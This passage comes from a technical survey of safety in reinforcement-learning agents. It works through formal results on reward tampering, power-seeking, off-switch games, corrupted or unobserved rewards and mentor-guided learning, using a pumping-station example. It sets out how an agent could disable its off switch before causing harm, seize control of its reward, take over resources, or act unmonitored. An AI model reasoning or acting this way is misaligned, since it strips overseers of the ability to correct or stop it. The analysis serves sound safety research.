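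Cohen explains the assumptions behind the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. There are six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, taking into account what an experiment could teach it.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming preference for the distal model.
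4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward, and the agent can find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in a game that it is possible to win.

Humanity is the weaker side in a competition with the agent for resources. An agent that already expects the maximum reward with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶ can still gain by raising that to 1 − 10⁻⁷, for example by building a defence against comets, so it has a use for all the energy it can get. According to *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news release about the paper, such an agent would leave people no energy for growing food.

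Whether the agent bothers to experiment depends on its discount factor. Suppose it earns 0.5 a day, a test costs one day's reward, and control of the camera would raise its reward to 1. If it gives the proximal model a probability *p*, testing pays when

γ · (0.5 + 0.5p) > 0.5, or p > (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.999, a probability just above 0.1% is enough, while an agent with γ = 0.9 needs more than 11%. Cohen therefore accepts that the argument does not apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents. He also exempts a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates the game and could be tampered with.

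A different objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing its task without getting reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning uses reward to shape an agent's behaviour, and that this need not make the agent value reward. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world.

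Cohen replies with the example of an agent playing a long series of unfamiliar video games. In each game, it can only learn what counts as success from something it observes, such as the score. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it, but this doesn't show that it would want to. People can know that a drug would feel better than anything else in their lives and still refuse it, and a player who wants to win may not want a score obtained by cheating. AIXI can't have such a preference, because it always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The argument is therefore strongest for the idealised agents of learning theory, and it applies to trained agents only as far as they plan in the same way.

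Other capable agents might also hinder a takeover. Cohen doubts that people could rely on them, because an agent that would seize control of its own reward if it could has no reason to refuse an offer of maximum reward forever. He agrees that taking over the world is very hard, and he thinks it possible, though not particularly likely, that agents advanced enough for the argument to apply are another 80 years away.

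Designers could try to remove the incentive. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) constructs an agent that, under a formal assumption, eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. It then has no incentive to gain power over people, but its reward also gives it no reason to avoid harming them. For this agent, every harm in the outside world is like draining the wetland in case C, and the shared-cost condition fails for every positive Δ.

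### Harm that goes unnoticed or comes late

Punishment can deter an agent from harm if people notice the harm and respond in time. Suppose that in case A the engineers either notice a drained wetland at once, with probability *q*, and switch off the agent, or never notice. Draining is then worth 0.6 × (1 − q) and leaving the wetland alone is worth 0.5, so the threat deters the agent if *q* is above 1/6. Engineers can easily achieve that for something as visible as a dry wetland. But some harm, such as the deaths from treatment 2 in the example of Richens and colleagues, leaves no trace that anyone could find.

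Even certain punishment can come too late to deter the agent. If the engineers always notice after *d* days, draining is worth 0.6 × (1 − γ^d). This exceeds 0.5 when *d* is at least 179 for γ = 0.99, or at least 1,791 for γ = 0.999.

In general, a lasting loss that starts *k* steps from now has weight γ^k in the agent's value, because

(1 − γ) · (γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …) = γ^k.

With γ = 0.99 and k = 1,000, the weight on the later loss is about 0.00004. If an agent earns 0.5 a day and will lose all of it from day 1,000, its value today falls by only 0.00002. An extra reward of 0.01 on the first day adds 0.0001, so the agent would accept the later loss to get it. With γ = 0.999, the weight is 0.37, and the agent would refuse.

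This also weakens the argument that a large enough catastrophe would harm everyone, including the agent. If the agent sets off a disaster that destroys both the town and the station after 1,000 days, the loss of the station hardly affects a short-sighted agent's choice. For a loss 100 years away to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.99998. An agent that patient would take the disaster seriously, but it would also have more reason to experiment with the source of its reward. A catastrophe for people also need not be one for a machine, which needs electricity but not food. Most harm is far too small or too local to endanger the agent, as when draining the wetland ruins the fishermen but doesn't damage the station.

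### Harm that pays

An agent can gain by destroying something people value if its reward leaves that thing out and the thing competes for limited resources with what the reward does include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world state s that has L attributes. People's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, limits how much there can be of all of them together. The agent's objective, or *proxy*, depends on only J < L of the attributes. The agent moves through feasible states, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound b_i.

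Their first theorem states that if the world settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled.

This need not be bad for people, since the lower bounds may be harmless. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is disastrous. For each utility level *u*, consider the set of feasible states in which people's utility is at least *u*. Suppose every such set is *compact*, which here means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Then any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually drive people's utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted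 attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if one of these sets is not compact, the agent can pursue some incomplete proxy without ruin being guaranteed.

Suppose the station divides a flow of 4 units of water between a town and the wetland. The agent can also pump groundwater from beneath the wetland, which makes the wetland's share negative. People's total loss from water shortage is 2^(−town's share) + 2^(−wetland's share), so each extra unit halves the loss in the place that receives it. The agent's reward depends only on the town's share.

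| Town's share (rewarded) | Wetland's share (omitted) | People's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 16.00 |

At first the agent helps people by pursuing its reward, because the town needs water more than the wetland does. Once the shares are equal, each further unit for the town does more harm than good. If the groundwater runs out when the wetland's share is −4, the agent stops there, and people's loss is 15 times what it was at the start. If the wetland's share could not fall below 1, the agent would stop with 3 units for the town, and people's loss would be 0.625, still less than at the start.

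Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the system divides a fixed amount of attention among them. Its designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity, which is hard to measure, and community well-being, which is harder still. Total utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

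In this model the harmful action is the reward-optimal one, as in case A, so the shared-cost condition fails. A better optimiser also reaches the harmful state sooner. But the theorem assumes that all attributes compete, so that taking from any of them frees resources for the others. Draining in case C frees nothing the agent can use, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't give a date by which utility must fall.

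Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can benefit from an incomplete proxy if they keep correcting it, provided the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. People can then reward the attributes that currently matter most to them and revise the list as the world changes. At the station, they would reward the town's share until both places have 2 units, and then stop the agent. Without those conditions, in the worst case, an agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and people would do best to switch it off at once. Correcting the proxy also works only if the agent does not prevent people from changing its objective or switching it off.

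### When people need the off switch

Being switched off is a trap for the agent in case D, so an agent that avoids traps has a reason to prevent shutdown, even when shutdown is the only way to save the wetland.

Threats of punishment strengthen that reason. Suppose that in case A the engineers have a 0.5 probability of noticing the draining and switching off the agent. Draining is then worth only 0.3, so the agent does better to leave the wetland alone and earn 0.5. But suppose it can also spend a day disabling the switch, earning no reward, and drain the wetland the next day. With γ = 0.99, this plan is worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, the most of the three. It remains the best plan unless the engineers have a probability of about 0.16 or more of catching the agent tampering with the switch and switching it off.

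Cohen makes a similar point about tampering with reward. An agent that takes control of its reward in a small, visible way risks a shutdown, which would make it lose far more than it gained. That risk disappears if the agent first makes sure nobody can shut it down. Small misconduct can therefore leave an agent worse off even if it would gain from a complete takeover.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that would let people switch it off. The agent aims to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person and has three choices. It can act without asking the person, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

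A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the other two choices, and its advantage over the better of them is

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Suppose the agent thinks U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting directly is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9 on average, because the person stops the action in the bad case. The 0.5 advantage of waiting comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty and the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones.

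The advantage of waiting can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. A cruder assumption, that the person decides wrongly with the same probability *e* in every case, simplifies the arithmetic. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e, which beats acting directly if *e* is below about 36%. If the agent thinks the bad case has only a 1% probability, it waits only if *e* is below about 5%. An agent that is certain of U waits only for a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring to the person can be wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

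Agents that maximise a fixed reward do not have this reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's decision is random and unrelated to U, waiting is never better than the best other choice. At the pumping station, an agent that learns only from its reward is in much the same position, because it learns nothing about that reward from the engineers' decision.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain about what the person wants has a strong incentive to wait, but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

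*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if a person and an agent know different things, the agent may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, suppose the agent knows which of two pump programs it has, and the engineer knows which of two control units the station uses. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent can run its program, ask permission or shut down, but it cannot tell the engineer which program it has. The table gives the value to the engineer of running each program.

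| | Control unit 1 | Control unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Program 2 | −6 | 2 |

If the agent always asks, the engineer can't tell which program it has, so she has to judge by the average for the unit. She refuses with unit 1, where the average is −1, and agrees with unit 2, where it is 0.5, which is worth 0.25 overall. The best plan for her is that the agent runs program 1 without asking and asks only when it has program 2. She then knows that a request means program 2, and she allows it only with unit 2. This plan is worth 1.25, although the agent bypasses her half of the time. If the agent could say which program it has, always asking would be worth 1.5.

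In all these games, the agent defers to one person's utility. If the engineer doesn't care about the fishermen, an agent that defers to the engineer will get permission to drain the wetland and then drain it.

### How common the incentive to stay on is

The agent in case D gains by staying on because its reward is higher when it is running. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how often this happens across all possible reward functions. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the reward that the agent could attain from the next step onwards. With V* scaled as before, this is

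POWER(s, γ) = E[ V*(s) − (1 − γ) · R(s) ] / γ,

where R(s) is the reward in the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and E averages over the reward functions.

Suppose the agent can keep the wetland intact, drain it, or let the engineers switch the agent off, and that each of the three states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Once the agent is off, it has only one possible future, so its power is 1/2. After draining the wetland, it can still choose between staying on and being switched off, so its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such rewards. While the wetland is intact, the agent has all three options, and its power is 3/4.

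Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut down the agent. "Most" here refers to the ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states, one of which is being off. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and a sufficiently patient agent prefers to stay on in the other four. With nine lasting alternatives to being off, the agent prefers to stay on in nine arrangements out of ten.

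Turner and colleagues mention researchers who attribute fears of power-seeking to anthropomorphism. The theorem partly answers that criticism because it does not assume any instinct for survival. But it makes the strong assumptions that the environment is a finite MDP, the reward depends on the state, and the agent follows an optimal policy. It also counts reward functions without regard to which ones designers would choose. A designer could give the highest reward to being off, and an optimal agent would then seek to be off. Seeking power can also conflict with earning reward. In case A, draining the wetland is optimal although it lowers the agent's power from 3/4 to 2/3.

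Later work relaxed the assumption that agents act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision procedures whose target can be changed by adjusting a parameter, such as the reward function. These include any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Turner's essay on reward disputes that this condition holds for one class of training methods.

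## Putting the harm into the agent's reward

An agent's own incentives protect people only in some environments, so the direct remedy is to include the harm in its reward. In case A, the agent drains the wetland because this raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.6 a day. A penalty of more than 0.1 for each day the wetland is dry outweighs that gain, whatever the discount factor.

A single penalty on the day of draining has to be much larger, because it must outweigh a permanent gain. One day's reward has weight 1 − γ in the agent's value, so the penalty must exceed 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99 and 100 for γ = 0.999. Over 10,000 days without discounting, it must exceed 1,000.

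A penalty just large enough to change the best policy gives little protection against a learner's mistakes. With a daily penalty of 0.11, the drained station yields 0.49 a day, so draining loses too little for low regret to rule it out. With a daily penalty of 0.5, it yields 0.1 a day, and case B's limit on early draining applies. The agent also has to know about the penalty in advance. If it can find out only by draining the wetland, it is no better off than the agent that cannot tell case A from case B.

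### A limit instead of a price

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a cost signal *c* of its own, with a limit *d* on the expected total:

maximise E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

The cost is 1 on the step that brings the history into the harm event H, and 0 on every other step. A history enters H at most once, so the expected total cost is the probability that the agent ever causes the harm. With d = 0, the agent in case A never drains the wetland. An agent that gains from the harm will use its whole allowance, so with d = 0.05 the agent's best policy is to drain on the first day with probability 0.05 and otherwise never, which is worth 0.505.

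The limit does not depend on how much the agent stands to gain. If draining earned the agent a reward of 0.9 a day instead of 0.6, a daily penalty of 0.3 would no longer stop it, but a limit of 0.05 would still keep the probability of draining at or below 5%. With a fixed penalty, the designers have to guess the largest gain the agent might find.

Discounting the costs along with the rewards weakens the limit. With γ = 0.99, draining the wetland for certain after 299 days has a discounted cost of just under 0.05, so the limit allows it, and the agent does almost as well that way as by taking a 5% chance of draining it immediately. The costs of irreversible harm should therefore not be discounted. The limit also applies only to a policy computed from known costs, so an agent that is still learning which actions drain the wetland may exceed it.

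Penalties and limits both need a signal of the harm. The designers may not have thought of the wetland, the agent may be unable to see it, or the signal may fail just when the wetland dries out.

### Harms the designer did not think of

An agent tends to reduce anything its reward omits as far as possible if this frees resources for what the reward includes. But the designer may have left something out only because they had other situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017), the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the environment the designer wrote it for.

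They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens, such as the time spent on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the intended weights and M̃ the design environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · w*·φ̃ ),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around:

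P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp( β · w*·φ̃ ) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly means solving a planning problem for each of them, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the agent works out how the written reward would make it behave in the design environment. It then pretends that an expert demonstrated this behaviour, and infers the reward from the demonstrations.

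Suppose the station's agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its designer cares about the wetland, in which case each dry day should count as a loss of 0.8, and a 90% chance that the designer doesn't care. The designer could have written a reward that protects the wetland or one that ignores it, and wrote the second. If the design environment was a simulator with no wetland, both rewards produce the same behaviour in it, so the omission is no evidence of what the designer cares about and the probability stays at 10%. If the simulator contained the wetland, an agent maximising the written reward would have drained it there. With β = 5, the probability of writing that reward is then about 3% for a designer who cares and 62% for one who doesn't, so the 10% falls to about 0.5%.

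Suppose the agent assigns a 10% probability to a penalty of 0.8 a day for draining the wetland. Draining still raises its expected reward by 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.02 a day, so an agent that maximises expected reward drains the wetland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample likely rewards and have the agent plan for the worst of them. In the worst case here, draining loses 0.7 a day, so the agent leaves the wetland alone.

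"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass, on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the reward does not mention. In the easier version, the agent has a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the harder one, it sees only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the designer builds the reward from examples of dirt, grass and target. An agent that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, because the reward's value there was arbitrary, while the agent that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better. Both agents did worse when the designer first trained a classifier on the three known terrains, since the classifier might label a lava cell as the target.

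The same caution keeps the agent away from good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect it will be important for the agent to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also needs the right reward, or something close to it, among the candidates. If no combination of features represents the wetland, the agent has no way to infer that the wetland matters. Penalties for side effects try to avoid this requirement by not naming particular harms. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and treats all of them as evidence about one intended reward. At the station, this would let engineers write one reward for a site with a wetland and another for a site without.

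### Harms the agent cannot observe

A penalty for dry days does nothing if the agent cannot find out whether the wetland is dry. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents whose reward depends on things they do not directly perceive. A donor who pays to prevent malaria in Africa, for example, never sees the person she saves.

Such a reward can be impossible to learn even when nothing is irreversible. In Kosoy's example, the agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent never finds out which is which. It can expect 0.5 per step, compared with 1 for an agent that knows, so its expected regret grows by 0.5 every step.

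Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards only to differences that some experiment could reveal. The *instrumental state* of the environment is the full set of probabilities of future observations, for every policy the agent might follow. Two situations that no experiment can tell apart have the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* R gives each instrumental state μ a number, subject to two conditions. It must be continuous, and it must be affine, which means that a 30:70 mixture of two states gets the 30:70 average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that every such function is the average result of an experiment,

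R(μ) = E[ r(h) ],

where *h* is the record of an experiment that starts in μ and is certain to end, and *r* gives the record a bounded score. Conversely, every such experiment defines an instrumental reward function.

Suppose the station's agent can send out a boat to measure the fishermen's catch. Its reward can then include the value people get from the wetland every day, even though the agent learns that value only on days when the boat goes out. Without a boat or any other way to find out, the world in which people fish and the world in which nobody does have the same instrumental state, so the agent's reward must be the same in both. The definition therefore keeps fully hidden harm out of the reward, which does not help the agent avoid it. Checking can also do damage, as in another of Kosoy's examples, where an agent shapes scrap metal inside a closed box and opening the shutter to see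 the result ruins it.

Kosoy also bounds the agent's average regret, taken over its initial beliefs, in finite MDPs where the agent sees every state but does not know what it is worth. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight, without knowing which metal is heavier, is in this position. As γ approaches 1, the regret is at most

C · ∛( (τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ).

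Here *t* is the longest expected duration of an experiment, D₁ and D₂ measure how complicated the possible reward functions are, τ is the largest bias span, and C is a constant. The algorithm acts for a while on a randomly drawn hypothesis, runs an experiment to estimate the reward, and repeats. The bound has a square root in place of the cube root when rewards are visible. With γ = 0.999, the factors that involve γ come to 0.19 under the cube root and 0.08 under the square root.

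The bound requires τ to be finite. If people's value is the agent's reward, τ is infinite, as the bias span was in case B. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the harm that the reward was meant to capture. An agent with Kosoy's reward cares about the fishermen but could still harm them while learning about them.

Being switched off causes another difficulty. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* illustrates it with a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the agent gets one special observation forever after its destruction, all its deaths have the same instrumental state and the same reward, whether or not the person survives. At the station, an agent that shut itself down to save the wetland would get the same reward afterwards as one that shut down while the wetland drained away. One could let the agent keep receiving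 true observations as a powerless "ghost", but Kosoy considers this fragile. The more promising idea is for the agent to learn from an advisor who knows which deaths are worthwhile. If the advisor would act to shut the agent down, the agent would then assist with its own shutdown. Kosoy thinks a regret bound for this combination is plausible but does not prove one.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model, which Parisi and colleagues had proposed the year before, in which observing the reward is part of the environment. The ordinary environment is paired with a *monitor*, which has its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the monitor either shows the agent the true environment reward or shows nothing. The agent still aims to maximise the sum of both rewards, including those it does not see.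 If a human supervisor goes home, for example, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same.

In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, but it receives a negative reward while monitoring is on. The best policy is to go to the rewarding cell with monitoring off, where the agent earns a reward it does not see. Similarly, once an agent has learned what harms the fishermen, we would want it to avoid harming them even when it does not see the harm.

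When some rewards may never be visible, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume they take the lowest possible value. They illustrate this with three paths. One leads to gold, one to a snake, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts it gives up on the third path, even if the treasure is there. Their algorithm spends some episodes trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen, and in the others it acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest. They prove that it comes close to the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps, which is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward.

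In one simulated grid, some cells gave a reward of −10 that the agent never saw, and the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time, even when it was switched on. The algorithm learned to avoid these cells and reach the goal, while an earlier method kept visiting them because it never corrected its random first guess about their value. The algorithm did better than the earlier method in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five.

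These attempts are a serious problem when harm is irreversible, because draining the wetland even once to see whether a reward appears does permanent damage. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because, like asymptotic optimality, it covers the agent's performance only from its current situation onward. A designer could omit the attempts and have the agent assume the worst from the start, but the agent must still be able to see what people gain from the intact wetland. If it can see neither that nor what they lose, the worst case is the same before and after draining, and in case A the agent's choice depends only on the extra 0.1 a day.

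*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) argues against requiring the agent to observe the reward for every combination of state and action, and studies agents that generalise instead. An agent that had seen other wetlands could spare the wetland by generalising, but that would depend on how similar they were.

### Signals that fail where the harm occurs

Suppose the station has a gauge that reports how full the wetland is, but the gauge sits in the water and jams at "full" when the wetland dries out. The designers' penalty for dry days then never applies. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues) models such failures as a *corrupt-reward MDP*. Each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function C_s, and the agent sees

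R̂(s) = C_s( Ṙ(s) ).

Regret counts only the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

The paper's theorem that unrestricted corruption makes learning nearly pointless has a short proof. Each world has a mirror world in which every true reward Ṙ becomes 1 − Ṙ and the corruption hides the change. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. A robot that suspects the reward it gets in the shower is corrupted therefore has no better reason to trust the reward it gets for baking cakes.

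Everitt and colleagues show that corrupt rewards can still mislead an agent under mild assumptions, where it can move freely between states, stay in any of them, and find many with high true reward. If at most two of ten doubtful states are corrupt, an agent that maximises the observed reward still has a worst-case long-run regret of 0.9 per step. A Bayesian agent that aims at the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence has the same worst-case regret. Both agents learn about a state only while they are in it, so they never get evidence that a high reward observed in a corrupt state is false.

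The agent does better if it can learn about a state from other states. Suppose reports from at most *q* states are false. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it receives reports on that state from a state known to be reliable, or from more than 2*q* states, since most of those reports must be true. With *q* = 1, three states are enough. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations and stories about human life could supply such reports, because people can evaluate or describe nearly any situation from anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, since the agent mostly learns about states close to the present one.

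This is an advantage when harm is irreversible. An engineer could tell the agent, while the wetland is still full, that a dry wetland is worth only 0.2 a day to people, so the agent would not have to drain it to find out. But the theorem does not ensure that the agent waits to be told. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and in the proof the agent learns the rewards by wandering at random through all the states.

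Without extra viewpoints, the agent can at least optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and good states are common, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 a step. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid where one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and a few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm (Q-learning) had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had the same observed average but a true average of 0.77. With only one goal tile, its true average was 0.05.

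A quantilising agent also begins by walking at random until it has visited every state. At the station, this walk would destroy the wetland before the agent made its first careful choice. If the agent has a mentor, designers can instead lead it to believe that corrupt states are traps, so that it avoids them.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Designers may describe the harm correctly in the reward and then spoil it by also rewarding steps that usually prevent the harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight mixture of means and ends in the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Repairs at the station can illustrate its three-state example. On an ordinary day the reward is 0, and there is a 1 in 15 chance that a leak appears the next day. A day of repairs has a reward of −1. The agent can finish the repair,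 which saves the wetland and earns 20 the next day, or it can keep repairing. Finishing every repair earns an average of 19 every 17 days, or about 1.12 a day. The worst policy is to repair for ever, which earns −1 a day.

Suppose the designers try to encourage repairs by giving the agent 1.3 for a day of repair work instead of −1. Finishing each repair earns 21.3 every 17 days, or about 1.25 a day, while repairing for ever earns 1.3 a day. So the best policy under the written reward is never to finish, and the leak stays open.

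Marklund and colleagues define the error precisely. Let V* now be a state's *relative value*, the extra total reward that an agent can expect from being there, compared with the long-run average. The written reward confuses means with ends to degree β if, apart from scaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V*,

where *r* is the true reward. In the repair example, the agent stops finishing repairs once β exceeds about 0.13. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the same thing happens if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

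Reward functions learned from people's choices are prone to this error because people choose partly based on what comes later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, and a standard method treats their choices as judgements of immediate reward, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to its goal and then stayed on the top rung.

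Shutdown is another of their examples. If people train an agent to switch itself off by giving it a little reward for each step towards doing so, the agent can get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. In case D, such an agent would resist the engineers because of a reward they meant to make it cooperate.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same sensitivity wherever the states that matter are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. Errors in the size of a penalty are often much less dangerous. In case A, any daily penalty above 0.1 for a dry wetland gives the same best policy, so designers who meant 0.8 but wrote 0.3 would still get an agent that leaves the wetland alone.

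## Guarantees that rely on a mentor instead of the reward

To penalize a harm through the reward, designers have to name it, and the agent has to be able to detect it. A mentor can make both unnecessary. If the engineer at the pumping station never drains the wetland, an agent that stays close enough to her conduct won't drain it either, even if nobody has told it that the wetland matters. Matching her reward is not enough, because an agent can get as much reward as she does and still destroy something she would have kept. The harms a guarantee rules out therefore depend on which part of the mentor's conduct the agent has to preserve.

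### An advisor who stays out of traps

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent either acts by itself or *delegates*. If it delegates, an advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and the result. The agent knows the reward of every state, but not how actions lead from one state to another. It starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each hypothesis describes the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it, and one of them is true.

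The algorithm divides time into intervals and does the following.

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
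3. It updates its beliefs on what it observes, including the advisor's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.
4. If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when none does.

The advisor has to be *ε-sane*. This means that it never takes an action outside A⁰, so it never enters a trap, and that in every state it takes some long-run optimal action with a probability above ε. If all actions are safe, even an advisor who chooses among them at random is ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of actions, so the agent can end up getting far more reward than its advisor.

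As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action passes the check only if the real advisor sometimes takes it in that state, and a sane advisor never enters a trap. The agent therefore gets past the "Heaven or Hell" problem without trying the unknown action itself. Delegation also becomes rare, because the agent learns about the advisor each time it delegates. It gains information at least proportional to ηε per delegation and has only ln N to learn in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N / (ηε). For N = 10, η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is about 23,000 times a constant.

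With suitable settings, and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is below

C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) )^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

A is the number of actions, C is a constant, and t is the average over the hypotheses of the rate that Kosoy uses to bound the loss from a non-fatal error. Regret is on the same scale as value, between 0 and 1, so the bound shows that regret vanishes as the agent becomes more patient, even though the environment contains traps. But the bound shrinks slowly. Ignoring C, with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 0, it falls below 0.1 only when γ is within about 4 × 10⁻¹² of 1.

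The check in step 2 does not involve reward, so it can also protect people. In case C, where draining leaves the agent's reward unchanged, an engineer who never drains the wetland is a sane advisor. With her as advisor, the agent never drains it unless it has dropped the true hypothesis from its list. The chance of dropping it, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1), or 0.9% with the numbers above, though it could be up to ten times higher in a particular world. But an engineer who occasionally drains the wetland is also a sane advisor in case C, and an agent she advises may drain it too.

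Case A, where draining raises the reward, is worse. Only draining is optimal there, so a sane advisor has to drain with a probability above ε, and Kosoy's bound does not apply to an engineer who never drains. If designers used the check with such an engineer, it would still stop the agent from draining, but the agent would want to drain and ask every day, and would learn nothing from the answers. The check also treats all positive probabilities of draining alike, so if the engineer drains the wetland on one day in a hundred, an agent that knows this may drain it on the first day.

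### Leaving exploration to the mentor

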